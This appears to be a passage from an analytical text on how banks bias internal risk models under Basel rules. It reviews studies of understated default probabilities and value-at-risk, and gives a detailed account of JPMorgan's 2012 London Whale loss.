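The same comparison is possible in the United States, where groups of banks share large loans. In *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, Plosser and Santos (2014) used reports that fifteen very large banks made to regulators between 2010 and 2013 on loans of at least $20 million. They compared each bank's PD for a loan with the median PD of all the banks reporting on that loan in the same quarter.

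Some banks consistently reported low PDs and others high ones. On average, the most optimistic bank's PDs were 25% below the median and the most pessimistic bank's were 69% above it. Such differences would arise even if no bank was gaming the rules, because some banks are more cautious than others. Plosser and Santos therefore tested whether a bank's bias depended on how much capital it had. When a bank's ratio of Tier 1 capital to risk-weighted assets was one percentage point lower, its PDs were on average 0.07 percentage points lower, against a median PD of 0.7%. The relation also held when they compared each bank with itself over time, so permanent differences in caution between banks do not explain it.

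Average PDs across whole portfolios could differ by as much as one percentage point between a bank with little capital and one with plenty. In the Committee's table, lowering the PD from 1.5% to 0.5% reduces the risk weight from 106% to 70%, or by about a third.

Low PDs are unlikely to be the cause of low capital, since reporting a lower PD raises a bank's capital ratio. The link between capital and PD could also arise if banks joined only the loans that they viewed more favourably than others did. To test this, Plosser and Santos looked at banks that had arranged the loan themselves, which have little choice about joining, and found a stronger link. The link was also stronger for loans that made up a larger part of the bank's portfolio, and for loans to private companies, about which outsiders know less. A low estimate saves more capital on a large loan, and a supervisor would find it harder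 to dispute for a private company.

They also found that PDs explained the interest rates on new loans less well at banks with little capital. These banks seem to have set rates using information that they left out of their reported estimates, which matches the German result.

Plosser and Santos did not compare the estimates with actual defaults, so they show that weak banks reported less risk than strong banks, but not which banks' estimates were right. Some of the fifteen banks were still on trial runs and did not yet use their estimates to set capital. US regulators have since moved to drop banks' own credit models from the rules. *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos 2018), an article with a revised title, reaches the same main conclusions.

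The German study found the largest bias among safe borrowers, and the American one found that capital mattered more for risky borrowers, but the two results measure different things. The German figures are ratios, so a PD of 0.06% against a default rate of 0.53% is nearly a ninefold error, even though the gap is less than half a percentage point. The American figures are gaps in percentage points, which tend to be larger when the PD is high. A bank also needs to cut a high PD by more points to save the same amount of capital, because required capital rises more slowly at high PDs.

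### Risk weights after approval, and risk from the trading book

*The Manipulation of Basel Risk-Weights* (Mariathasan and Merrouche, 2013) makes a wider but less precise comparison, using whole banks. It covers 115 banks from 21 OECD countries between 2004 and 2010, all of which eventually received approval to use their own estimates. After approval, the ratio of a bank's risk-weighted assets to its total assets fell by 0.029, from an average of 0.515. For the average bank, that fall raised the reported capital ratio from 10.57% to 11.21% with no change in capital.

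The Committee intended some fall in risk weights, because it had set the formula to compensate banks for the cost of building the models. Mariathasan and Merrouche considered four causes: banks may have shifted to safer loans, measured risk more accurately, made mistakes in their models, or manipulated them. The fall occurred mainly at banks with little capital. It was smaller in countries with strict rules for outside auditors, and larger in countries where one supervisor had many of these banks to watch. Honest mistakes in models should not depend on how many banks a supervisor watches.

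The study also covered banks that failed or needed a rescue during the crisis. At banks without approval to use their own default estimates, the ratio of risk-weighted to total assets rose before the failure or rescue, as it should when loans go bad. At banks with approval it did not rise, and at those that also had little capital it fell.

Annual accounts show little about what kinds of loan a bank makes, so when Mariathasan and Merrouche controlled for types of lending, their sample shrank to 148 observations. With those controls, the average effect of approval was no longer statistically significant, although weak banks still reported larger falls in risk weights than strong ones. The researchers also found no rise in bad loans at the weak banks, which is evidence against faulty models as the cause of the falls. But a weak bank may be slower to admit that a loan has gone bad. Mariathasan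 and Merrouche conclude that manipulation explains part of the fall.

A bank's capital requirement covers both its trading and its lending, so pressure from one can affect how it reports the other. *A Comprehensive View on Risk Reporting*, which draws on supervisory data, finds that banks with more risk in their trading book report lower risk weights on their loans, and that the relation is strongest when capital requirements are binding. A bank short of capital could also correctly report lower weights because it had shifted to safer borrowers, but the study attributes the pattern to the discretion that internal models allow. If that is right, a supervisor who checks the trading and loan models separately could miss the connection.

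### The supervisors' comparisons and the banks' reply

For a study published in 2013, the Basel Committee had 32 large banks rate the same governments, banks and companies. The banks broadly agreed on how to rank the borrowers by risk but not on how risky each one was. For a bank with a capital ratio of 10%, the differences could move the ratio by as much as 1.5 to 2 percentage points in either direction, though the change was within one point for most banks.

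The Committee also estimated that up to three quarters of the variation in risk weights between banks came from real differences in their assets, and this estimate became the banks' main defence. Europe Economics' *The Uses (and Abuses) of Modelling Adjustments* (2016), commissioned by a trade association of European banks, adds that the European Banking Authority, the EU's banking regulator, reached a similar figure in a 2014 exercise on loans that rarely default. Much of the remaining variation could come from national differences in the rules, or from real differences in how banks recover money from defaulting borrowers, which affect LGD.

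Scarce data can produce large differences too. Suppose a bank has lent to 400 companies for five years and each has a true annual PD of 0.1%. The bank should expect two defaults. If defaults are independent, it has a 41% chance of seeing one or none, which would give an estimated PD of 0.05% or less, and a 5% chance of seeing five or more, which would give an estimate of at least 0.25%. PDs of 0.05% and 0.25% have risk weights of 20% and 49% in the Committee's table, so two honest banks with identical borrowers could have risk weights that differ by a factor of about two and a half.

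These points explain why risk weights vary, but not why they are biased downward. If every bank reported half the true PD, comparing banks would show no variation. Scarce data should produce high estimates as often as low ones, and it does not explain why a bank's estimates would fall when its capital runs down. The German and American studies compared lenders to the same company, so differences in borrowers cannot account for their results. Differences between national supervisors cannot account for the German results either, because that study involved only one. But scarce data also makes gaming easier. When the evidence fits any PD between 0.05% and 0.25%, a bank can pick a low figure and a supervisor will struggle to show that it is wrong.

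Europe Economics also collected data on banks' changes to their models and tested whether banks made more changes when capital was scarce or expensive. It found no link and concluded that the case against internal models was "at present unproven". This is evidence against the simplest form of gaming, in which a bank under pressure adjusts its model. However, the German bias arose on new loans while the PDs of existing borrowers did not change, so it could exist without any recorded change to a model.

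The European Central Bank, which took over supervision of the euro area's largest banks in 2014, began checking their models in 2017 in a programme of about 200 on-site inspections. In 2021 it reported that the review had raised risk-weighted assets for the models it covered by about 12%, or €275 billion. At 8%, that is €22 billion of extra required capital. Behn and colleagues estimated a larger shortfall, €34.7 billion, for German company loans alone, but the two figures are not directly comparable because theirs uses default rates from a recession and supervisors had already tightened many models by 2021. The increase shows that approved models had understated risk by the supervisor's standards, but it does not show whether the banks had intended this. The Committee's own response was to limit the benefit of internal models, chiefly with an output floor.

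### Regulating a bank that can hide its better model

A supervisor who sees only one model cannot tell whether the bank is withholding a more accurate one. Jean-Edouard Colliard analysed this problem in a 2019 article in *Management Science*. In his theory, a supervisor can audit models to discourage banks from choosing the one most favourable to them, but audits are costly, and the capital rule itself should take that cost into account.

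Suppose, as a simplified example, that a bank needs €8 of capital for a risky loan and €2 for a safe one, and each euro of capital costs it 5 cents a year more than debt. Passing off a risky loan as safe saves the bank 30 cents. If the largest penalty a supervisor can impose is €1.50, the supervisor must catch the bank at least 20% of the time to remove the incentive to cheat. If the requirements were €7 and €4, the bank would save only 15 cents, and a 10% chance of detection would be enough. So the best rule makes capital requirements less sensitive to risk than they would be if the supervisor could see the true model. The drawback is that safe loans need more capital than they should and risky loans need less.

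Colliard also considers a national supervisor that thinks the international requirement is too strict for its own banks. Such a supervisor may tolerate biased models because they bring capital closer to the level it prefers. Outsiders could not distinguish this from a failure to notice the bias. Colliard discusses two remedies, backtesting and a minimum ratio of capital to total assets, which no risk model can lower.

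Yaron Leitner and Bilge Yilmaz published a related theory the same year in the *Journal of Financial Economics*. Their concern is that a bank may respond to close monitoring by not investigating its risks at all. Suppose a bank can make a loan without studying it, or study it first and learn which of three types it is:

| Type of loan | Chance | Value to society | Value to shareholders |
|---|---|---|---|
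| Good | 60% | +$10 | +$8 |
| Middling | 20% | −$5 | +$4 |
| Bad | 20% | −$10 | −$2 |

Limited liability makes the middling loan attractive to shareholders although it loses money overall. If the bank doesn't study the loan, the regulator allows it because it is worth $3 to society on average, and shareholders expect $5.20. If the bank studies the loan and keeps the result private, it avoids only the bad type. Shareholders then expect $5.60 and society gains $5. If the regulator sees everything the bank learns, it also blocks the middling type. Society would then gain $6 from a study, but shareholders would expect only $4.80, less than the $5.20 they expect without one. The bank would therefore rather not study the loan, and society gets $3.

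In this example, the regulator does best by looking at the bank's private results half the time. The bank is then just willing to do the study, and society gains $5.50. If bad loans cost shareholders $10 instead of $2, the bank would want the study even under full monitoring, and the regulator should look every time. Leitner and Yilmaz find that close monitoring is best when a bank's private gain from better information is large, because the bank will investigate anyway, or very small, because there is little information to lose. When the gain is in between, a regulator who wants banks to build good models has to let them profit from some of what they learn.

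## 2012: JPMorgan's model change and the London Whale loss

In 2012 a few traders in JPMorgan Chase's London office lost $6.2 billion on credit derivatives after the bank told them to reduce risk-weighted assets. Investigators could read the bank's emails, whereas in the German and American studies of default estimates, banks' motives had to be inferred from loan records. A task force of the bank's own managers published its account in January 2013. The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published a 300-page report that March, after a nine-month investigation.

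### An instruction to cut risk-weighted assets

At the end of 2011 JPMorgan had about $400 billion more in deposits than it had lent out. A unit called the Chief Investment Office invested this money, mostly in highly rated bonds. The unit also ran a Synthetic Credit Portfolio, meant to offset some of the bank's losses if borrowers defaulted (Zeissler, Bennett and Metrick 2014, *JPMorgan Chase London Whale Z*). The portfolio held credit default swaps, the kind of insurance contract that AIG had sold, mostly on indices of 100 or more companies. Some of the contracts covered only a tranche of an index's losses.

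In December 2011 Jamie Dimon, the chief executive, and Douglas Braunstein, the chief financial officer, told the unit to shrink the portfolio during 2012. The bank was preparing for Basel III, the stricter rules that the Basel Committee had agreed after the financial crisis. Dimon testified to a Senate committee in June 2012 that the unit's risk-weighted assets would otherwise have tripled under the new rules, according to the trade-press report *JP Morgan loss was bungled attempt to cut Basel III RWAs*.

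The traders were also supposed to keep the cost of the reduction low and preserve the chance of a profit if a company unexpectedly went bankrupt. The portfolio had gained about $400 million that way in November 2011, when the parent of American Airlines filed for bankruptcy. Closing positions would have achieved the reduction but neither of the other two aims. Few dealers traded these contracts, so closing a large position meant accepting a poor price. The traders estimated in January that closing about a third of the portfolio would cost around $500 million.

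### Adding positions instead of selling them

In late January Bruno Iksil, the senior trader, suggested expanding a strategy that the desk had begun in 2011. The desk would buy more protection on high-yield companies, which have weak credit ratings, and sell protection on stronger, investment-grade ones. The fees from the protection sold would help pay for the protection bought. Because one side tended to gain when the other lost, a risk model would offset one against the other, and measured risk could fall without the bank closing any positions.

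The price of protection, called the spread, is a yearly fee expressed as a percentage of the amount insured. Suppose the spread is 6% on the high-yield index and 1% on the investment-grade index, and all contracts have four years left. If the high-yield spread rises by a tenth, to 6.6%, protection bought at 6% becomes worth about 0.6% × 4 = 2.4% of the amount insured. On $10 billion, that is a gain of $240 million. If the investment-grade spread also rises by a tenth, it rises by only 0.1 percentage points, so the desk must sell $60 billion of protection on that index to lose the same $240 million. The desk then also pays and receives the same yearly fees, $600 million each way. The table shows what happens to this invented portfolio when spreads move.

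| Movement in spreads | $10bn of high-yield protection bought | $60bn of investment-grade protection sold | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both rise by 10% | +$240m | −$240m | $0 |
| Both fall by 10% | −$240m | +$240m | $0 |
| High-yield falls by 10%, investment-grade by 5% | −$240m | +$120m | −$120m |
| High-yield falls by 10%, investment-grade rises by 5% | −$240m | −$120m | −$360m |

The unit used a measure much like the first row, the change in the portfolio's value if every spread widened by a tenth. Zeissler and colleagues describe it as the only risk limit that the unit's managers heeded. In the example it is zero, and it stays zero if the desk doubles both sides, while the loss in the last row doubles to $720 million. Offsetting also requires large positions, because each dollar of high-yield protection needs six dollars on the other side. The portfolio's net size, after cancelling contracts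 that offset each other exactly, tripled from $51 billion at the end of 2011 to $157 billion on 31 March 2012.

This was position choice, because the desk changed what it held. It chose positions whose measured risk was low because the measure assumed that two markets would move together. The markets diverged in the first months of 2012, when the protection that the desk had bought lost value faster than the protection it had sold. Selling protection also added to the credit risk that the portfolio was supposed to offset.

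### The new value-at-risk model

As the positions grew in January, the unit exceeded its value-at-risk limit for four days in a row and pushed the whole bank over its own limit of $125 million, for a one-day loss at 95% confidence. Dimon approved a temporary increase in the bank-wide limit to $140 million, due to expire at the end of the month.

Patrick Hagan, a mathematician who worked with the London traders, had been developing a replacement model since 2011, and the unit argued that the old model overstated the portfolio's risk. According to an internal estimate based on positions on 18 January, the switch would cut the unit's value-at-risk by 44%, to $57 million. The bank's Model Review Group, which had to approve new models, approved this one on 30 January. For the same positions on 27 January, the old model gave a value-at-risk of $132 million and the new one gave $66 million.

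This was an example of model choice, and it brought the unit back within its limit just before the temporary increase ran out. The bank told its main supervisor, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, about the breaches and the new model, and Senate investigators criticised the agency for not following up.

The new model ran on a series of spreadsheets, and staff copied data from one to the next by hand. The Model Review Group had noticed this and asked the unit to automate the process, but the unit never did. One formula was meant to measure the change in a spread relative to its average level:

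relative change = (new − old) / ((new + old) / 2).

The spreadsheet divided the change by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average. When a spread moved from 100 to 110, the result should have been 10/105, or 9.5%, but the spreadsheet gave 10/210, or 4.8%. Halving every movement halves the estimated volatility and so roughly halves value-at-risk. The bank's task force could not establish when the mistake had entered the spreadsheet or whether it affected every contract, so nobody knows how much of the fall in value-at-risk on 30 January came from the error and how much from the model's design.

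On 6 April, Bloomberg and the *Wall Street Journal* reported on the positions of Iksil, whom other traders called the London Whale. On 10 April the portfolio lost about $400 million in one day. That was six times the new model's January figure and three times the old model's, so the old model would not have prepared the bank for such a loss either. But under the old model, the unit would have stayed over its limit in February, while the portfolio was still growing.

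On 13 April Dimon told investors the affair was a "tempest in a teapot". That day the bank reported that the unit's average value-at-risk for the first quarter was $67 million. On 10 May the bank went back to the old model, restated the average as $129 million, and disclosed a loss of about $2 billion since the end of March. It discovered the mistake in the formula only after deciding to go back to the old model.

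### The comprehensive risk measure

One-day value-at-risk captures little of the risk in contracts that a bank may need months to sell. After the financial crisis, the Basel Committee therefore added a capital charge for credit tranches and the positions that hedge them. Banks call it the comprehensive risk measure. It estimates how much a portfolio could lose over a year from defaults, downgrades and changes in spreads, at 99.9% confidence. The estimate sets required capital, and risk-weighted assets are 12.5 times required capital, so each extra $1 billion of estimated loss adds $12.5 billion to risk-weighted assets.

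In February 2012 the measure put the Synthetic Credit Portfolio's possible loss at $6.3 billion, about twice the January estimate. A senior risk manager in the Chief Investment Office dismissed the number as "garbage". The traders expected measured risk to fall because they believed that the new positions offset the old ones. The unit's staff suspected that the bank's central modelling group, which calculated the figure, had made a mistake. The central group reviewed the positions and replied that the increase came from the trades themselves, because the unit had added about $33 billion of sold protection since January.

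Converting the two models' figures to a 99.9% loss over a year allows a comparison with the $6.3 billion estimate. Under a normal distribution, a 99.9% loss is 1.88 times a 95% loss, and the square-root rule for time multiplies it by about 16 for a year of 250 trading days. The combined factor of about 30 turns the old model's $132 million into about $3.9 billion and the new model's $66 million into about $2 billion. Allowing for defaults, more extreme markets and a larger portfolio, $6.3 billion was a plausible extension of the old model's figure but hard to reconcile with the new model's. The three numbers cover slightly different sets of positions, so the comparison is only approximate.

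The eventual loss was $6.2 billion, so Senator Carl Levin, who chaired the investigation, said the projection had turned out to be accurate. But a loss as large as a 99.9% estimate should occur about once in a thousand years, so if a portfolio loses that much within months, the estimate was probably too low. The portfolio kept growing after February, and once the press revealed its size, other investors traded against the bank, which no model built on past prices would have included.

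The two sides of the strategy largely cancelled out in both value-at-risk and the limit based on a 10% widening. They offset each other much less in the comprehensive risk measure, so the trades raised the figure that the bank most needed to reduce. Some staff responded by beginning to look at how the measure was calculated instead of closing positions.

### Hagan's proposals

In March Hagan wrote to the central modelling group with a way to "optimize the firm-wide capital charge". He thought the bank might be "leaving $6.3 billion on the table", meaning capital it might not need. The risk measure's $6.3 billion was a separate figure, an estimate of loss.

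His idea used a choice that the rules left open. Tranches had to go through the comprehensive risk measure. Positions in a whole index could go through it as well if they hedged the tranches. Otherwise they fell under another charge, the incremental risk charge, which covered defaults and downgrades but not ordinary movements in spreads. Hagan wanted the bank to choose the dividing line that gave the lowest total. Here is how that could work, with invented figures for a set of tranches and two index positions, A and B:

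| Where the bank puts the index positions | Comprehensive measure | Incremental charge | Total capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both under the incremental charge | $4.0bn | $2.0bn | $6.0bn |
| Both with the tranches | $4.5bn | none | $4.5bn |
| A with the tranches, B under the incremental charge | $3.0bn | $1.0bn | $4.0bn |

A gains when the tranches lose, so grouping it with them lowers their charge. B loses when the tranches lose, and the incremental charge ignores part of its risk. The bank holds the same contracts in all three rows. This is placement, although the contracts would move only between two regulatory categories within the bank. If A is a hedge, the rules intended it to go with the tranches. A bank games the rules when it chooses each position's category by its effect on the total. It then leaves B out because B makes the tranches riskier.

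A member of the central group phoned Hagan after the email. Carrier Management, an insurance trade magazine, reported that the colleague told him there was "a bit of sensitivity around this topic" and added, "What I would do is not put these things in email." The bank accepted some of Hagan's ideas for sorting the credit derivatives into categories and rejected others, an outcome Senate investigators described as a compromise.

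### Deliberate manipulation or bad management

The Senate investigators concluded that staff had deliberately tried to lower the bank's measured risk. They wrote that efforts to artificially reduce its capital requirements "were both discussed and pursued by the bank's quantitative experts". The bank replied that it had acknowledged mistakes, but said its senior managers had acted in good faith and never meant to mislead anyone.

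The task force's account focused on poor management. Its interim report, JPMorgan Chase's *CIO Task Force Update* (2012), described the unit's judgement, execution and escalation of problems in the first quarter as poor, and noted that scrutiny of the portfolio had not kept up as it grew more complex. The final report added that the portfolio had no size limits of its own, and that Hagan had never built a value-at-risk model before and had too little help. The task force also accepted that Dimon could have tested what he was told more thoroughly.

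Both accounts have limitations. A senior executive who worked for Dimon led the task force. *JPMorgan's London Whale review* (Gandel, 2013), a *Fortune* article, points to a passage in which the task force called its views on Dimon "consistent with the conclusions he himself has reached". The task force also warned that regulators might see the facts differently, in a passage quoted in Wall Street On Parade's *JPMorgan Puts Jamie Dimon Underlings In Charge of Investigating Dimon's Failures*. The task force's report left out Hagan's email and the replies to it. The Senate investigators could not interview Iksil or his London colleagues and relied on documents, recordings and notes of the bank's own interviews.

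The evidence on the value-at-risk model suggests something between deliberate gaming and honest error. Work on the model began months before the January breaches, so the unit did not invent it to escape them, and no evidence has emerged that anyone planted the spreadsheet error. But the unit's staff pressed the reviewers to finish in January, and JPMorgan's own task force conceded that this pressure may have made them readier to overlook flaws. The forecast that measured risk would fall by 44% without any trade might have made the reviewers more suspicious, but it was instead a reason to hurry.

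A mistake can last longer if it lowers measured risk. If the spreadsheet had accidentally doubled the unit's value-at-risk, the traders would have hit their limits at once and looked for the cause. An error that halved it helped them stay within their limits, so they had little reason to check. A bank that checks its risk model only when the results are inconvenient will tend to correct errors that raise its capital requirement and keep those that lower it, even if every error is innocent.

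The evidence of intent is much stronger for the proposals on capital. Hagan stated the aim in writing, and the phone call suggests that his colleagues knew it would look bad. It is less clear whether the proposals were improper, because the rules gave banks some choice of category and the central group rejected part of the plan. The proposals also can't explain the trades, because the traders had adopted their strategy in January and Hagan wrote in March. The instruction to cut risk-weighted assets cheaply, which was neither secret nor unusual, explains the trades well enough.

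Separately, from January the traders stopped valuing their largest positions at the midpoint between dealers' buying and selling prices and used whichever side of the range made their results look better. By mid-March a spreadsheet kept by Julien Grout, the junior trader, showed a gap of $432 million between the reported values and the midpoints. The bank's internal controllers raised no objection, but the task force later found evidence that the traders had not valued the positions in good faith. In July 2012 the bank reduced its reported first-quarter revenue by $660 million. If the traders did this to hide losses, it was closer to fraud than to gaming. US prosecutors charged Grout and Javier Martin-Artajo, Iksil's manager, in August 2013 but dropped the case in 2017 without a trial. Iksil was not charged because he had agreed to cooperate.

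### The loss and the penalties

Ina Drew, the head of the Chief Investment Office, stopped the trading on 23 March, a day after the portfolio broke the limit based on a 10% widening of spreads. The bank needed the rest of the year to close the positions, and most of the loss came after trading stopped. The loss reached $5.8 billion by mid-July and $6.2 billion by December. That was about a third of the bank's 2011 profit and 3.4% of its shareholders' equity, so JPMorgan absorbed it without difficulty, but a bank with less capital would have been in serious trouble.

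Drew retired in May 2012, and in July the bank fired Iksil, Martin-Artajo and Achilles Macris, the head of the London office. In January 2013 JPMorgan Chase signed consent orders with the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency. The orders required it to repair its controls. That autumn it settled with five regulators for a total of $1.02 billion. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency received $300 million, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority about $220 million, the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission $200 million each, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission $100 million.

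## 2014 to 2026: studies of whether banks under-report trading risk

JPMorgan's investment office roughly halved its value-at-risk figure when it needed a lower one, but one case cannot show what banks usually do. From 2014, economists looked for a wider pattern in the trading losses and value-at-risk figures that large banks publish. They started from a trade-off that the 1996 rules create for every bank with an approved model. Reporting a low figure reduces required capital now, but if losses exceed that figure too often, the multiplier rises and the bank needs more capital later.

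### How much a low figure saves

The bank in the earlier example has a true one-day value-at-risk of $10 million and needs $94.9 million of capital. If it reports $7 million, its required capital falls to $66.4 million once the sixty-day average reflects the lower figures. With normally distributed losses, its losses will exceed the reported figure on about 5.2% of days, or 13 times a year. That puts it in the red zone with the top multiplier of 4, which raises its required capital to $88.5 million. This is still $6.3 million less than if it reported truthfully, because a multiplier of 4 on 70% of its true risk equals a multiplier of 2.8 on all of it, and an honest bank's multiplier is normally 3.

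The highest multiplier, 4, is only a third above the lowest, 3, so it can offset an understatement of risk of at most 25% (4 × 0.75 = 3). The table gives the average result for different degrees of misreporting, allowing for chance variation in the number of exceptions.

| Reported share of true value-at-risk | Expected exceptions in 250 days | Average multiplier | Required capital compared with an honest bank |
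|---|---|---|---|
| 110% | 1.3 | 3.00 | 8% more |
| 100% | 2.5 | 3.05 | the same |
| 90% | 4.5 | 3.26 | 4% less |
| 80% | 7.8 | 3.67 | 4% less |
| 70% | 12.9 | 3.95 | 9% less |
| 50% | 30.6 | 4.00 | 34% less |

The multiplier applies to the bank's own risk figure, so the penalty shrinks as the understatement grows. In this example, raising the multiplier from 3 to 4 increases required capital by $31.6 million for an honest but unlucky bank, but by only $15.8 million for a bank that reports half its true risk. The bank that under-reports therefore has more to fear from losing approval for its model than from the higher multiplier.

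The saving also comes before the penalty. At 13 exceptions a year, the bank reaches its fifth after four or five months, and supervisors count exceptions only once a quarter. Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017) point out in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* that this delay helps a bank most when it is short of capital. By the time the multiplier rises, markets may have recovered and the bank may be able to raise money on better terms.

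A bank can also vary its understatement over time. Seixas and Barbosa (2019), in *Optimal Value-at-Risk Disclosure*, calculated the percentage of its own estimate that a bank should report each day to minimize its capital charges. That percentage depends on the current multiplier, the number of exceptions so far and the time left until the next review. The optimal policy is generally to under-report while the bank has few exceptions and over-report once it has many. This policy cut average required capital by 4.3% in simulated markets and by 7.2% on a test portfolio based on the S&P 500 share index. It works best for a bank that estimates its true risk accurately.

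### Exceptions before, during and after the crisis

Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng read the financial reports of large American, Canadian and European banks from 2002 to 2013. Sixteen commercial banks gave enough detail on their 99% value-at-risk and their exceptions, giving 497 quarterly observations. A quarter has about 63 trading days, so an accurate model should produce 0.63 exceptions per quarter on average. The last column below converts the exception counts into an error in the reported value-at-risk, assuming normally distributed losses.

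| Period | Exceptions per bank per quarter | Implied error in reported value-at-risk |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 to 2006 | 0.09 | 28% too high |
| 2007 to 2009 | 1.52 | 15% too low |
| 2010 to 2013 | 0.15 | 21% too high |
| All years | 0.54 | 2% too high |

On average over the twelve years, the banks were almost exactly as cautious as the rules required. But they overstated their risk in calm years, when few of them were in danger, and understated it in the crisis, when losses were reducing their capital. A supervisor who looked only at the average would have approved the models. The early studies that found overstated risk in the late 1990s and early 2000s covered mostly calm markets, so they could not have shown that banks understated risk in a crisis.

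The crisis figures may simply show that every model missed the jump in volatility, so Begley and colleagues tested whether banks with less capital had more exceptions. They grouped the observations by how far a bank's equity at the start of the quarter was above or below its own average. Banks in the lowest group averaged 1.17 exceptions during the quarter, against 0.15 in the highest. In the lowest group, 29% had at least one exception, against 11% in the highest.

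Their main regression compares each bank with itself over time and with other banks in the same quarter. They measure capital as equity divided by total assets, because value-at-risk affects the regulatory capital ratio. When a bank's equity-to-assets ratio was one standard deviation lower, it had on average 1.17 more exceptions in the following quarter. They estimate that this corresponds to under-reporting risk by about 20%. A calculation using the normal distribution gives 18%.

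One standard deviation is a big change, equivalent to equity falling from 6% of assets to about 3.7%. The capital at stake was modest on average. In 2008 the value-at-risk charge averaged $1.7 billion per bank, or 4.1% of Tier 1 capital, so cutting it by 20% would have saved about 0.8% of Tier 1 capital. At the most exposed bank, though, the charge was 13.3% of Tier 1 capital. The effect was stronger at banks with larger trading books, which could save more capital. It was almost twice as strong after the bank's share price had fallen by 5% or more, when selling new shares is harder. In the last quarter of 2008, just after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, one standard deviation less equity was associated with 4.35 more exceptions.

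### Bad models as a rival explanation

Some banks may have been less prepared for the crisis than others. A model that adjusts slowly to rising volatility will produce many exceptions, and the same losses will reduce the bank's equity. Low equity and frequent exceptions would then occur together even if no bank had deliberately under-reported its risk. Comparing each bank with itself over time and with other banks in the same quarter does not rule this out, because the weakness could affect a particular bank only during the crisis.

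Begley and colleagues used the step in the penalty scale to try to separate the two explanations. A bank's fifth exception in a year raises its multiplier by 0.4 and requires it to defend its model to the supervisor, while each later one adds only 0.1 or 0.15. A bank that expects to stay in the green zone therefore has good reason to report a cautious figure, but a bank that expects to leave it anyway has less to lose from another exception. Model quality should not change suddenly at the fifth exception.

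The researchers counted each bank's exceptions over the previous three quarters. Banks with up to three could expect to finish the year in the green zone, and those with four to eight in the yellow zone. In the next quarter, the first group had 0.28 exceptions on average and the second 2.38. Among banks close to the boundary, with two to seven past exceptions, the averages were 0.50 and 2.48. The link between low equity and later exceptions was also stronger in the yellow group. As a check, the researchers moved the boundary to other points and found no meaningful effect.

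This is the cleverest part of the study but also the least well supported, because only 24 observations fall in the yellow group. Exceptions come in clusters, so a bank that has just had four is probably in a turbulent period and likely to have more, whatever risk it reports. Clustering does not easily explain the jump at the boundary, but 24 observations are too few to locate a jump precisely.

The results also held in other checks for bad models, when Begley and colleagues left out 2007, the year in which models had the least time to adjust, and when they controlled for a bank's exceptions in the previous quarter. Reported value-at-risk normally rises after a volatile year in the stock market, but it rose less at banks with little equity, which suggests that those banks under-reported risk by choosing lower volatility estimates. This evidence is statistically weak, because chance alone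 would produce a result at least this strong about 8% of the time.

When the researchers dropped the whole crisis, from mid-2007 to the end of 2009, the link between equity and exceptions disappeared from the full comparison. That fits both the incentive explanation, since capital is scarce in a crisis, and the bad-model explanation. The study gives good evidence that self-reported figures were least reliable at the weakest banks in 2007 to 2009, but weaker evidence that those banks intended this.

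### Fees and intraday profits in the backtest

Exception counts are unreliable because most banks include fees and intraday trading in the results they test. Suppose a bank's daily results on its overnight positions have a standard deviation of $10 million, so its value-at-risk is $23.3 million and it expects 2.5 exceptions a year. Adding $3 million of steady fees to each day's result would lower the expected number to 1.1, and the bank could then report 13% less risk and still expect 2.5 exceptions. Volatile intraday results have the opposite effect. With a standard deviation of $5 million and no fees, they would raise the expected number to 4.7.

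*The Pernicious Effects of Contaminated Data in Risk Management* (Frésard, Pérignon and Wilhelmsson, 2010) examines the annual reports of the 200 largest commercial banks for 2005 to 2008. Fewer than 6% of the banks tested their models on clean figures (results on the previous day's positions alone). Only about 7% removed fees, and 28% removed intraday trading. Banks with clean figures averaged 6.12 exceptions, against 3.18 for the whole sample. Under the Basel zones, 23.5% of models tested on clean figures would have been rejected, but only 10.8% of those tested on results that included both fees and intraday trading. By a rough calculation, using contaminated figures could cut an average bank's capital for trading risk by 17%.

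Most of these banks were following the rules. When the United States adopted the 1996 amendment, its regulators defined an exception using the bank's actual result, including fees. In 2006 they proposed requiring clean figures. Leading banks agreed that this made more sense but said it would be extremely burdensome. Banks that use clean figures are also larger and more often European, so other differences between the banks may explain part of the gap in exceptions. The gap remained, however, when Frésard and colleagues controlled for size, risk and regulation.

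The Spanish bank La Caixa published its exception counts on both clean figures and actual results. In 2007 it had eight exceptions on clean figures and three on actual results, because fees hid the other five. In 2008 it had five on clean figures and nine on actual results, because its intraday trading had become more volatile. This makes Begley and colleagues' numbers harder to interpret. In calm years the true number of exceptions was probably higher than banks reported. In the crisis, some exceptions may have come from trading that value-at-risk never covered, so a bank could have had them without under-reporting its risk.

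### Choices inside the models

Begley and colleagues could not see how banks calculated their figures. Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova, in *Strategic Risk-Modelling by Banks*, collected 17 large banks' disclosures about their models from 2002 to 2019 and examined three choices that the rules leave to the banks.

A bank must first decide how to generate possible losses. In historical simulation, it applies the price changes of each past day to its current positions and ranks the results. With one year of data, the 99% figure depends on the two or three worst days, and it can drop when one of them becomes more than a year old. In Monte Carlo simulation, the bank estimates how much prices vary and move together, then draws thousands of random scenarios. The bank must also decide whether to calculate a ten-day loss directly or multiply a one-day loss by the square root of ten, and whether to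 use more than the required one year of data.

| Choice | Reported value-at-risk | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo instead of other methods alone | 10% higher | 57% fewer |
| Scaling up a one-day figure instead of calculating ten days directly | 13% higher | 70% fewer |
| More than one year of data | 50% higher | 38% more |

The last row looks odd because a longer data period should give higher figures and fewer exceptions. In 2008 and 2009, however, a long data period diluted the crisis data with data from calm earlier years. Without those two years, the difference in exceptions is small and statistically insignificant.

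The estimates differ in quality. The 10% effect of Monte Carlo simulation is only weakly significant, because banks rarely change their method. Only one bank in the sample, Morgan Stanley, changed the length of its data, so the 50% figure compares different banks and may reflect other differences between them. The holding-period result depends on which figures a bank chose to publish.

None of the three choices measurably changed a bank's chance of a penalty. The banks averaged 0.35 exceptions a quarter, and the multiplier rises only at about 1.25 a quarter over a year. A bank could therefore usually switch to a less conservative method, have somewhat more exceptions and stay in the green zone. Banks had room to do this because their risk estimates were conservative, which supervisors had found reassuring.

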